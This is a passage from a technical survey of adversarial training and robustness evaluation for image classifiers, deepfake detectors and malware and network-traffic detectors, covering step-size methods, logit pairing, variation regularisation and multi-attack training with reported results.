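SORA checks whether the gradient keeps its direction during an attack step, and this check also gives early warning of the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run, the gradient's alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure fell at about the same time, but computing it requires an extra gradient.

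SORA uses the gradients at the start and end of each step to choose the size of the next attack. It is a second-order method, meaning that it takes account of how the slope changes as well as the slope itself. If the loss along the attack direction $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ is a parabola that curves downwards, its peak is at a step size of

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

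where $g$ is the gradient at the start of a step of size $\alpha$ and $g'$ is the gradient at its end. If the slope halves during the step, $r$ is 0.5 and the peak is twice as far away. If the slope has reversed, $r$ is negative and the attack has overshot the peak.

In practice, SORA replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, or about five colour levels, and averages $r$ over earlier batches. It caps the resulting maximum step at twice the budget, so with a budget of eight levels, the maximum is 16 levels when $r$ is above about 0.68 and about ten when $r$ is 0.5. SORA then picks a random step between zero and this maximum for each colour value.

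SORA made the most difference on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 35.5%, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for each of two earlier fast methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% and the better of those two methods reached 17.2%, but SORA's clean accuracy was nine points higher. On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so SORA had little to adjust.

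On PathMNIST, removing SORA's rule for choosing the step size reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice for each colour value reduced it only to 45.4%. These results support adjusting the step to the curvature of the loss more than they support varying step sizes, which Teymourian and colleagues emphasise.

### Logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues introduced logit pairing in March 2018 and reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. They used attacks designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class, with a budget of 16/255. Each attack took at most ten steps of up to 2/255, and it takes at least eight such steps to get from the clean image to the edge of the budget.

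Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of PGD steps to 100, from the released code's default of 20, reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. When the attacker would accept any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss were sometimes bumpier than for an undefended network, and the attack needed more steps, but it succeeded just as often.

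The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result for the released network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues add that the released network was trained on clean images plus the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

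Mosbach and colleagues tested that mixture on Tiny-ImageNet with the same budget. Pairing raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 46.3% to 45.2%. They could not tell whether this gain was real or whether the attack was still missing some harmful inputs because the loss surface was bumpier. Even if real, the gain is much smaller than the 24 points Kannan and colleagues had reported for pairing over adversarial training alone.

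### How to check a claim

The simplest check is to strengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling. More steps and more random starts help. The step size also matters, and Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over it systematically.

Attacks that don't use gradients can reveal masking. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the slope of the loss from its values at random nearby points. It reduced the accuracy of the digit network with logit squeezing to 54.1%, while PGD with its usual settings left it at 70.6%. An attack with full access to the model should not do so much worse than one with less information, so the gap was a warning that PGD was not working properly. A better-tuned PGD attack reduced accuracy to 5.0%, so SPSA had also greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

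A tester can also create harmful images on another model and try them on the defended one. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing harmful inputs. Passing this check proves little, however. Logit pairing passed it in Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, with 46.7% accuracy under attacks created on other models and 27.9% under direct attacks.

Evaluators can check whether an attack works by increasing its budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than giving the same answer every time. A working attack should normally bring accuracy to zero at a much smaller budget. If accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is probably failing.

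The tester should also adapt the attack to the penalty, as in the earlier example of dividing the logits by 1,000. If the penalty flattens the loss around clean images, the attacker can start farther from the clean image or maximise the difference between two logits, which may still have a useful slope.

AutoAttack makes part of this work routine. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, most of the recently published defences were tested with AutoAttack, and those presented as improving on PGD training without extra data were less robust than reported. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it does not replace an attack designed for the penalty in question.

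### A weight penalty that seems to stop PGD

In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) combine adversarial training with a penalty on the squared weights. They report that PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an undefended MobileNetV2, a small image network, from 92.19% to 26.26%. With the defence, the network's accuracy was 85.62% both with and without PGD.

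The study also tested FGSM, BIM and C&W. BIM is like PGD without the random start, while C&W searches for a small change that causes a mistake instead of using a fixed budget. The listed budget for FGSM, PGD and BIM is 0.1. The table shows accuracy for three of the six networks.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, undefended | 92.2% | 48.1% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 84.6% |
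| MobileNetV2, defended | 85.6% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 3.4% | 22.5% |
| ResNet50, undefended | 93.1% | 61.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet50, defended | 87.8% | 18.4% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, undefended | 89.1% | 30.9% | 37.2% | 21.9% | 78.3% |
| AlexNet, defended | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The defended MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 resisted PGD but did much worse than the undefended versions under the other three attacks. FGSM changes each colour value by no more than 0.1, so its success means that true robust accuracy within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 is at most 15.6% for MobileNetV2 and 18.4% for ResNet50. A working $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack with 100 steps, the number the study lists, should have found many of the same mistakes.

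PGD also looks weak against the undefended networks. In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, ten steps with a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy. Here, 100 steps with a larger budget left the undefended networks with between 26% and 47% accuracy.

The paper does not give enough detail to explain this. It does not specify the norm for PGD, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 would allow far smaller changes than an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Its formula for the PGD images used in training has only one small step. It also does not specify which attack was used to train the networks in the table, so it is unclear whether they were trained against PGD. Gradient masking is another possible explanation.

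The accuracy drop is a poor measure on its own. AlexNet's drop is zero under every attack, but its accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The paper also reports conflicting accuracies for the defended ResNet50 under C&W, with 91.5% in a table comparing the method with earlier defences and 0.0% in the main results.

Pham and colleagues tested four attacks with full access to the model, on six networks and several data sets. They do not report tests with random restarts, larger budgets, gradient-free attacks, an attack adapted to the penalty, or AutoAttack, and they leave attacks crafted on other networks for future work.

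## What happens when the attacker does something else?

A defence that stops every attack within its budget can still fail against an attacker who exceeds that budget or makes a different kind of change. In experiments on images, deepfakes and malware, some protection often carries over to a new attack, but most is lost.

### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

Dai and colleagues compare the source threat model $S$, which the defender trains against, with the target threat model $T$, which the attacker uses. The adversary is foreseen if $T$ allows only changes that $S$ also allows, and unforeseen if $T$ allows everything in $S$ and more. A defender who trains against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 has foreseen an attacker limited to 4/255, but not one who can use 12/255.

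The worst-case loss under $S$ bounds the expected loss only if the adversary was foreseen. An unforeseen adversary can push the expected loss above that bound, and training doesn't directly show by how much.

Many new attacks fit neither definition. For instance, an attacker who shifts pixels sideways makes changes that an $\ell_\infty$ budget may forbid, but can't make all the changes that the budget allows. Dai and colleagues let the attacker choose between the old changes and the new ones, so $T$ always contains $S$.

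The simplest unforeseen attack is one with a larger budget than the classifier was trained for. When Hou and Liu attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet using PGD at 8/255, networks trained for half that budget were three to seven points less accurate than networks trained for the full budget. Networks trained for an eighth of it were 23 to 30 points less accurate.

Write $\hat{L}_S$ for the average worst-case loss on the training examples, and $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the expected worst-case losses on new data under the two threat models. The gap between what the defender measures in training and what the attacker can cause then has two parts:

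$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{new attack}} + \underbrace{(L_S - \hat{L}_S)}_{\text{new data}}$$

Suppose the loss under the known attack is 0.6 on the training examples and 0.9 on new ones, and a new attack raises the loss on those new examples to 2.4. The total gap is 1.8, of which 0.3 comes from the new data and 1.5 from the new attack. Earlier theoretical work bounded only the part that comes from new data.

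### How far the features can move

Dai and colleagues bound the other part by measuring how far an attack can move a network's features. They split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier that turns the features into scores. The variation of $h$ under a threat model $N$ is the largest distance between the features of any two inputs that the attacker can reach from the same original, averaged over the data:

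$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

For a single linear feature $w \cdot x$ and a norm budget $\epsilon$, the variation is $2\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. This is twice the largest possible drop in a linear classifier's margin, because the two inputs can move in opposite directions.

The bound is

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the scores. The proof is short. Since $T$ contains $S$, the worst input under $S$ and the worst input under $T$ are both inputs that the attacker can reach under $T$. Their features can't be farther apart than the variation allows, so their losses can't be farther apart than $\rho\sigma$ times that distance.

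The defender needs a low loss under the known attack as well as low variation, because a classifier that gives every input the same scores has no variation but cannot tell classes apart.

### When a penalty on the known attack carries over

The defender can't compute the variation under $T$ without knowing $T$, but can compute it under $S$. A penalty on $V(h, S)$ is guaranteed to lower the bound for the unknown attack if there is an expansion function $s$ that links the two:

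$$V(h, T) \le s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

This must hold for every feature extractor that the defender might train. The function must also increase with its input, never fall below it, and approach zero as its input does. The bound then becomes

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

The defender does not need to know $s$. As long as $s$ exists, reducing variation under the known attack lowers the bound under the unknown one.

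With linear features, doubling a norm budget doubles the variation, so $s(z) = 2z$. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear $s$ also exists when the attacker can choose between budgets in two different norms, provided there is a limit on how much more the features amplify some directions than others.

In other cases no expansion function exists. Suppose the known attack can only brighten two pixels by the same amount, and a linear feature gives them weights of 5 and −5. The attack leaves the feature unchanged, so its variation is zero. An attacker who can change one pixel by 0.1 can move the feature by 0.5, or by 5 if the weights are 50 and −50. The variation under the known attack is zero for both sets of weights, so it can't bound the variation under the new one. Ordinary training is an extreme case, because $S$ contains only the original input and the variation is zero for every network.

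No one has proved that expansion functions exist for neural networks. Dai and colleagues looked for them by measuring variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each of two source attacks. In every comparison between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This suggests the condition can hold in practice, at least for networks trained in similar ways.

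Their method, variation regularisation, adds the penalty to the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2$$

To compute the penalty for a norm budget, the program starts two copies of an image at random points within the budget and uses PGD to push their features as far apart as possible. In the main experiments, the features are the network's logits. The penalty compares the two most different copies the attacker could make, whereas logit pairing compares a clean image with an attacked copy. The extra search can triple the computation needed for training.

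### The price of breadth in clean accuracy

Dai and colleagues trained networks against either $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 or $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5. They tested each network against the attack used in its training and four others: $\ell_\infty$ changes of 12/255, $\ell_2$ changes of 1, StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and Recolor, which alters an image's colours. Source accuracy is accuracy under the training attack. Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

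| Data set, network and source attack | Variation penalty | Clean | Source | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_\infty$ | No | 85.93% | 49.86% | 1.10% |
| | Yes | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |
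| ImageNette, ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | No | 80.56% | 49.63% | 25.68% |
| | Yes | 78.01% | 50.80% | 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | No | 60.92% | 36.01% | 0.40% |
| | Yes | 51.53% | 38.26% | 3.11% |

The first network withstands the attack it trained against on two thirds of the images, but withstands all five attacks on only one image in 300. StAdv causes most of this drop, reducing accuracy to 0.76%, while Recolor causes hardly any additional errors. The $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces accuracy to 6.44%. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 12/255 is an $\ell_2$ change of about 2.6, five times the budget used in training.

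The penalty raises accuracy under StAdv to 34.40%, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack becomes the most damaging, with accuracy at 13.43%. But for the ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy under the larger $\ell_2$ attack stayed at about 25%.

Defending against more kinds of attack lowers clean accuracy further than adversarial training alone. The wide network would have about 95% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers this to 86%, and the variation penalty lowers it to 73%. Accuracy against the known (source) attack hardly changes, so a defender who tested only that attack would see a 13-point loss in clean accuracy and no benefit.

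The price also rises with the strength of the penalty. These are the results for the wide network:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93% | 1.10% |
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 3.42% |
| 0.3 | 83.47% | 9.81% |
| 0.5 | 80.43% | 12.06% |
| 0.7 | 72.73% | 14.72% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises union accuracy by 8.7. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points and raises union accuracy by only 2.7. According to the break-even formula of Samsinger and colleagues, the first increase improves overall accuracy across altered and unaltered images if the attacker alters more than 22% of images and always uses the most harmful of the five attacks. For the last increase, the threshold is 74%. Even at the highest weight, such an attacker succeeds on 85% of images.

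The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the source attack. Perceptual adversarial training limits changes by a distance designed to match how different two images look to people. With a small perceptual budget, adding the variation penalty raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy on a similar set of attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the perceptual budget instead raised union accuracy to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

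A penalty on the logits could make a network look robust by making its gradients less useful to an attacker. AutoAttack's gradient-free search found no further mistakes after its other attacks had run, which is evidence against this for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. That evidence does not cover StAdv, where the gain was largest, because AutoAttack does not include it.

### How well the bound predicts the damage

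Dai and colleagues concede that their bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under a new attack. They tested it using the straight lines fitted to their ResNet-18 networks. For a network trained without the penalty on $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, the predicted loss at 16/255 was 12.85 and the measured loss was 2.44. For a network with low variation, the prediction was 3.64 and the measurement 1.76.

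Two predictions were too low, both for networks trained on $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5 and attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The predicted loss was 1.91 and the measured loss 1.93 without the penalty, compared with 1.16 and 1.51 with it. An upper bound should never be lower than the true value, so the fitted lines do not provide a guarantee. They depend on the variation PGD finds, and PGD can miss the two most different copies.

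The bound also does not depend on how similar the two attacks are. If $T$ and $S$ are identical, the gap between their losses is zero, but the bound is still $\rho\sigma V(h, S)$. A tighter version in the same work measures the distance in feature space from each input under $T$ to the nearest input under $S$, and uses the largest of these distances. This distance is zero when $T$ and $S$ are identical, but the defender needs to know $T$ to compute it.

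### Deepfake detectors

The data can change along with the attack. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested both kinds of change on five detectors that tell real faces from faked ones. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains four kinds of fakes, with attacked copies making up a fifth of the training images. They used PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack that also manipulates the fine-detail patterns that many detectors rely on. All three had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255.

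The next table shows the share of attacked FaceForensics++ images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the five detectors.

| Attack used in training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |

Training a detector on one of the three attacks almost eliminated the errors that attack caused, but left many of the errors caused by the other two. All three attacks stay within the same budget, so training against the worst change within that budget would have covered them all. These detectors were trained only on the output of particular attack programs, and Serrano and colleagues conclude that they learned to recognise the traces each program leaves.

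The figures near zero probably overstate the protection, even against the attack used in training. The test images came from attacks on the undefended detectors, so the results do not measure how well attacks made directly on the defended ones would work.

Serrano and colleagues then changed the data set, the detector the attacker used to prepare the images, or both. The new data came from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes use a different face-swapping method. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks.

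| Attack used in training | Same data, same detector | Same data, other detector | New data, same detector | New data, other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |

On familiar data, every kind of adversarial training helped, even when the attacker had prepared the images on another detector. On new data, only training on FPBA reduced the errors, and by no more than six points. Detectors trained in the other ways did worse than undefended ones, including those trained jointly on all three attacks, which had done best on familiar data. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to attack traces as they appear in the training data.

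The evidence of harm is strongest for FGSM training. With PGD training, the average error rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, but a second measure in the study, the relative reduction in successful attacks, shows a benefit of about 10% on new data. The error rates also include images that a detector would have misclassified without an attack, and Celeb-DF-V2 was harder to begin with. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) adds that the study groups its results into broad types of mismatch, which makes it hard to tell which differences between detectors matter.

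Adversarial training barely reduced clean performance here. Serrano and colleagues measured clean performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. It was 95.4% without adversarial training and between 94.3% and 95.5% with it. On the new data, it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. The AUC does not depend on the threshold a detector uses to separate real from fake, so errors at that threshold could have risen without lowering the AUC.

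### Malware and network attacks

Malware detectors show a similar gap between attacks, and also lose clean accuracy. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained seven Android malware detectors against one of two attacks that choose from the same list of changes. One picks the change that looks best at each step, so its examples are much alike. The other learns a strategy by trial and error and produces more varied examples.

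After training on the first attack, 35.6% of malware still evaded the detectors using that attack, and 62.4% did so using the second, more varied attack. Training on the second attack reduced these figures to 16.3% and 9.9%. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, was 80.4 on unaltered apps before training. It fell to 77.3 after training on the first attack and 74.8 after training on the second.

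Varied examples did not protect the detectors against new kinds of change. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors using only half of the possible changes. An attacker limited to the same half evaded them 8.7% of the time, but one who could use the full list did so 91.3% of the time. The second attacker is unforeseen in Dai and colleagues' sense, since the full list contains every change used in training. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders need to keep updating their training as attackers gain new options.

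An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack instead of disguising a known one. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) studies detectors of attacks in network traffic. Zaro compared how well they caught slightly altered versions of known attacks with how well they caught a whole family of attacks left out of training. Zaro set each detector's alarm threshold with the aim of flagging 1% of harmless traffic.

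| Detector | Altered known attacks caught | Unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

None of these detectors was trained adversarially, so the results do not measure the effect of a penalty. They do show that robustness to small changes is a poor guide to performance on new attacks. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, an exact search showed that almost no allowed change could hide a known attack, so its robustness was not the product of a weak test. It still missed most traffic from unseen families.

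An altered attack stays close to the original, but a new family of attacks may look quite different. All four detectors caught floods of traffic from many computers even when that family was left out of training, probably because the training data still included floods from single computers. Port scans, which probe a machine for open services, resemble the other families less, and XGBoost caught only 10% of them when they were left out of training.

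## Does a broad defence do better than an attack-specific one?

A broad defence is meant to hold against several attacks, or against attacks the defender did not train on. If the attacker uses only the known attack, an attack-specific defence usually does about as well or better, with higher clean accuracy and less computing time. If the attacker can pick the most harmful of several attacks, the attack-specific defence may protect hardly any inputs.

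### Weight decay as a general defence

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights without assuming any particular attacker. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that it was a sounder defence than adversarial training. Later work did not adopt that view, but the 2018 comparison shows how the two methods differ.

Suppose an input lies at a distance $d$ from a linear classifier's boundary, with $d$ positive on the correct side. Its margin is $\lVert w\rVert_2 d$, and an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ changes its logistic loss from

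$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2 d}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad \log\left(1 + e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2 (d - \epsilon)}\right)$$

Adversarial training shifts every example towards the boundary by $\epsilon$. Weight decay reduces $\lVert w\rVert_2$, which makes the loss fall more slowly with distance without changing the distances.

Weight decay and adversarial training both give confidently classified examples more influence on the weights, because they raise the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. With $\lVert w\rVert_2 = 5$, an example at distance 1 from the boundary has a wrong-class probability of 0.7%. Reducing $\lVert w\rVert_2$ to 0.5 raises it to 38%, and an attack of size 1 raises it to 50%. If $\epsilon$ is larger than most examples' distances from the boundary, adversarial training moves most examples to the wrong side. Galloway and colleagues consider training unstable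 in that case, whereas too much weight decay only makes the model underfit.

A later study returned to the task on which Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM, telling handwritten 3s from 7s with logistic regression. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, weight decay reduced the error under FGSM from 99% to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Much of this gain came from the starting weights, which were the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Before training, these weights already gave an FGSM error of about 60% and a clean error of 5.2%.

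Stronger weight decay gave similar results from random starting weights. At a clean error of about 4%, the FGSM error was 64% with an $\ell_2$ penalty and 43% with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The $\ell_1$ penalty matches an $\ell_\infty$ attack such as FGSM, so knowing the attack helped even with weight decay.

Training on FGSM did even better against FGSM, giving 71% accuracy under the attack and about the same clean accuracy, 96%. But Galloway and colleagues could reduce this classifier to guessing by turning a few pixels fully white at the positions of its most extreme weights. The classifier with weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

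In one CIFAR-10 experiment, adding weight decay to PGD training of a small four-layer network usually raised accuracy under PGD by three to six points for budgets below 16/255. Weight decay is now routine in adversarial training. The networks in the following comparisons also use it at its usual strength, but they still fail against attacks they were not trained on.

### Training on several attacks at once

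A defender who can write down $K$ attacks can train on all of them. If $L_k$ is the loss under attack $k$, the usual choices are

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_k L_k \qquad \text{random: } L_k \text{ for one } k \text{ per batch}$$

Suppose an image has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.6 under three attacks. Average training minimises their mean, 1.0, so the first two losses still influence the update. Maximum training minimises only the third until another attack produces a higher loss, which is closer to what union accuracy measures. Average and maximum training must run all $K$ attacks on each batch, while random training runs one.

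In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared all three on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. They used four attacks: $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, StAdv, which shifts pixels, and Recolor, which alters colours. Mean accuracy over the four attacks was almost the same for average training (54.5%) and maximum training (54.2%). But union accuracy was 30.4% for average training and 37.4% for maximum training, so a defence with a respectable mean can still be weak against an attacker who picks whichever attack works.

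Random training had a union accuracy of 30.8%, about the same as average training, and took 13 hours instead of 52.

### Which attacks help or harm one another

Training on one attack can strengthen or weaken a network against another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 attacks, including norm-bounded changes and visible effects such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trained it further on one attack after another, for three epochs each. After each round, they measured how accuracy under the attacks had changed.

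Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks improved robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, but training on $\ell_2$ attacks reduced robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The budgets may partly explain this, since the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

Training on $\ell_1$ attacks or on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, improved robustness to many other attacks. Training on JPEG compression or a wood-grain pattern did the most harm. Training on most of the visible effects reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks, and over all pairs of training and test attacks, the losses outweighed the gains.

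Wang and colleagues explain the harm by how far each round moves the network's weights. If a round changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the average loss over an old and a new attack changes by at most about

$$-\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi + \frac{1}{2}h\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between $g$ and the gradient for the new attack, and $h$ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is the cost of going too far. With $\lVert g\rVert = 1$, $\cos\psi = 0.5$ and $h = 10$, the bound guarantees an improvement only for changes smaller than 0.1. The more the two attacks conflict, the smaller $\cos\psi$ becomes, and the shorter the safe distance.

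The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of conflicts between attacks from those of unstable training. Training lasted only three epochs, and training on one of the attacks reduced robustness to that same attack.

Choosing a new attack for every batch keeps the weights from moving too far in one attack's direction. Wang and colleagues also favour attacks whose recent use in training lowered the losses under all attacks, but they occasionally try neglected ones. On CIFAR-10, this gave 85.3% clean accuracy and a weighted average of 51.8% under attack, compared with 84.6% and 51.4% when attacks were chosen at random. The 0.4-point gain under attack is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain was larger on photographs of house numbers, where the weighted average was 57.8% compared with 55.9% for random choice.

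Average training was no more robust than random choice on CIFAR-10, with a weighted average of 51.5%, and took about 20 times as long. That makes it hard to justify running all 21 attacks on every batch. However, these results do not include union accuracy, the measure on which maximum training does better.

### Separate copies with merged weights

Another way to limit conflicts is to train a separate copy of the network for each task and merge the copies' weights. In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), one copy can learn from clean images, another from $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a third from $\ell_2$ attacks. After every batch, the merged weights $\theta_g$ move slightly towards a weighted mean of the copies:

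$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,(\gamma_1\theta_1 + \gamma_2\theta_2 + \gamma_3\theta_3)$$

where the $\gamma$ values add up to 1. From epoch 75 of 120, the program also resets every copy to the merged weights every five epochs. The copies have time to specialise but cannot drift far apart. The result is a single network of ordinary size.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$.

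| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ losses | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| Merged copies for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Merged copies for clean, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

Average training gained robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks but lost five points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The two merged copies did better than $\ell_\infty$ training on all three measures, so a broader defence does not always reduce accuracy against the known attack. Some of the gain may come from averaging weights over time, which also helped ordinary adversarial training in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

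*Generalist++* reports a "union" score of 55.7% for the two merged copies, but this is the mean of the two robust accuracies. Union accuracy in the usual sense cannot exceed the lower of them, 46.2%. The merged networks' advantage over ordinary adversarial training was smaller on ImageNet, at one or two points. With ten-step PGD, training all three copies takes about 46 passes through the network per batch, roughly twice as many as training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone.

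### Adding attacks one at a time

A defender may not know all the attacks in advance. In continual robust training, the defender trains the network on one known attack, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever someone discovers another. Dai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on the first attack and fine-tuned for 10 on each new one.

They added a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked logits:

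$$\lambda \max_{x' \in C(x)} \lVert z(x') - z(x)\rVert_2$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from $x$. The penalty resembles logit pairing, but its attack searches for the copy with the most different logits instead of the one with the highest loss. It is also close to variation regularisation, which compares two attacked copies with each other. For any network, the variation penalty is between one and two times as large as this one.

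The reason for the penalty is a bound on how much a network's losses can differ under two attacks. If $L_1$ is the higher loss and $L_2$ the lower, then with high probability

$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)} \lVert z(x') - z(x_i)\rVert_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)} \lVert z(x') - z(x_i)\rVert_2\right) + D$$

Here $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and $D$ accounts for using a sample of $n$ examples. The argument relies on comparing both attacked copies with the clean input. If one attack can move the logits by at most 3 from their clean values and the other by at most 1, the two copies' logits are at most 4 apart, so their losses differ by at most $4M$.

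Unlike the bound for variation regularisation, this one does not require the new attack to include every change the old one allows. But it contains the distance for the new attack, which a penalty on the old attack may not reduce. It also compares two attacks on the same network, so it does not directly limit forgetting when fine-tuning changes the network's weights.

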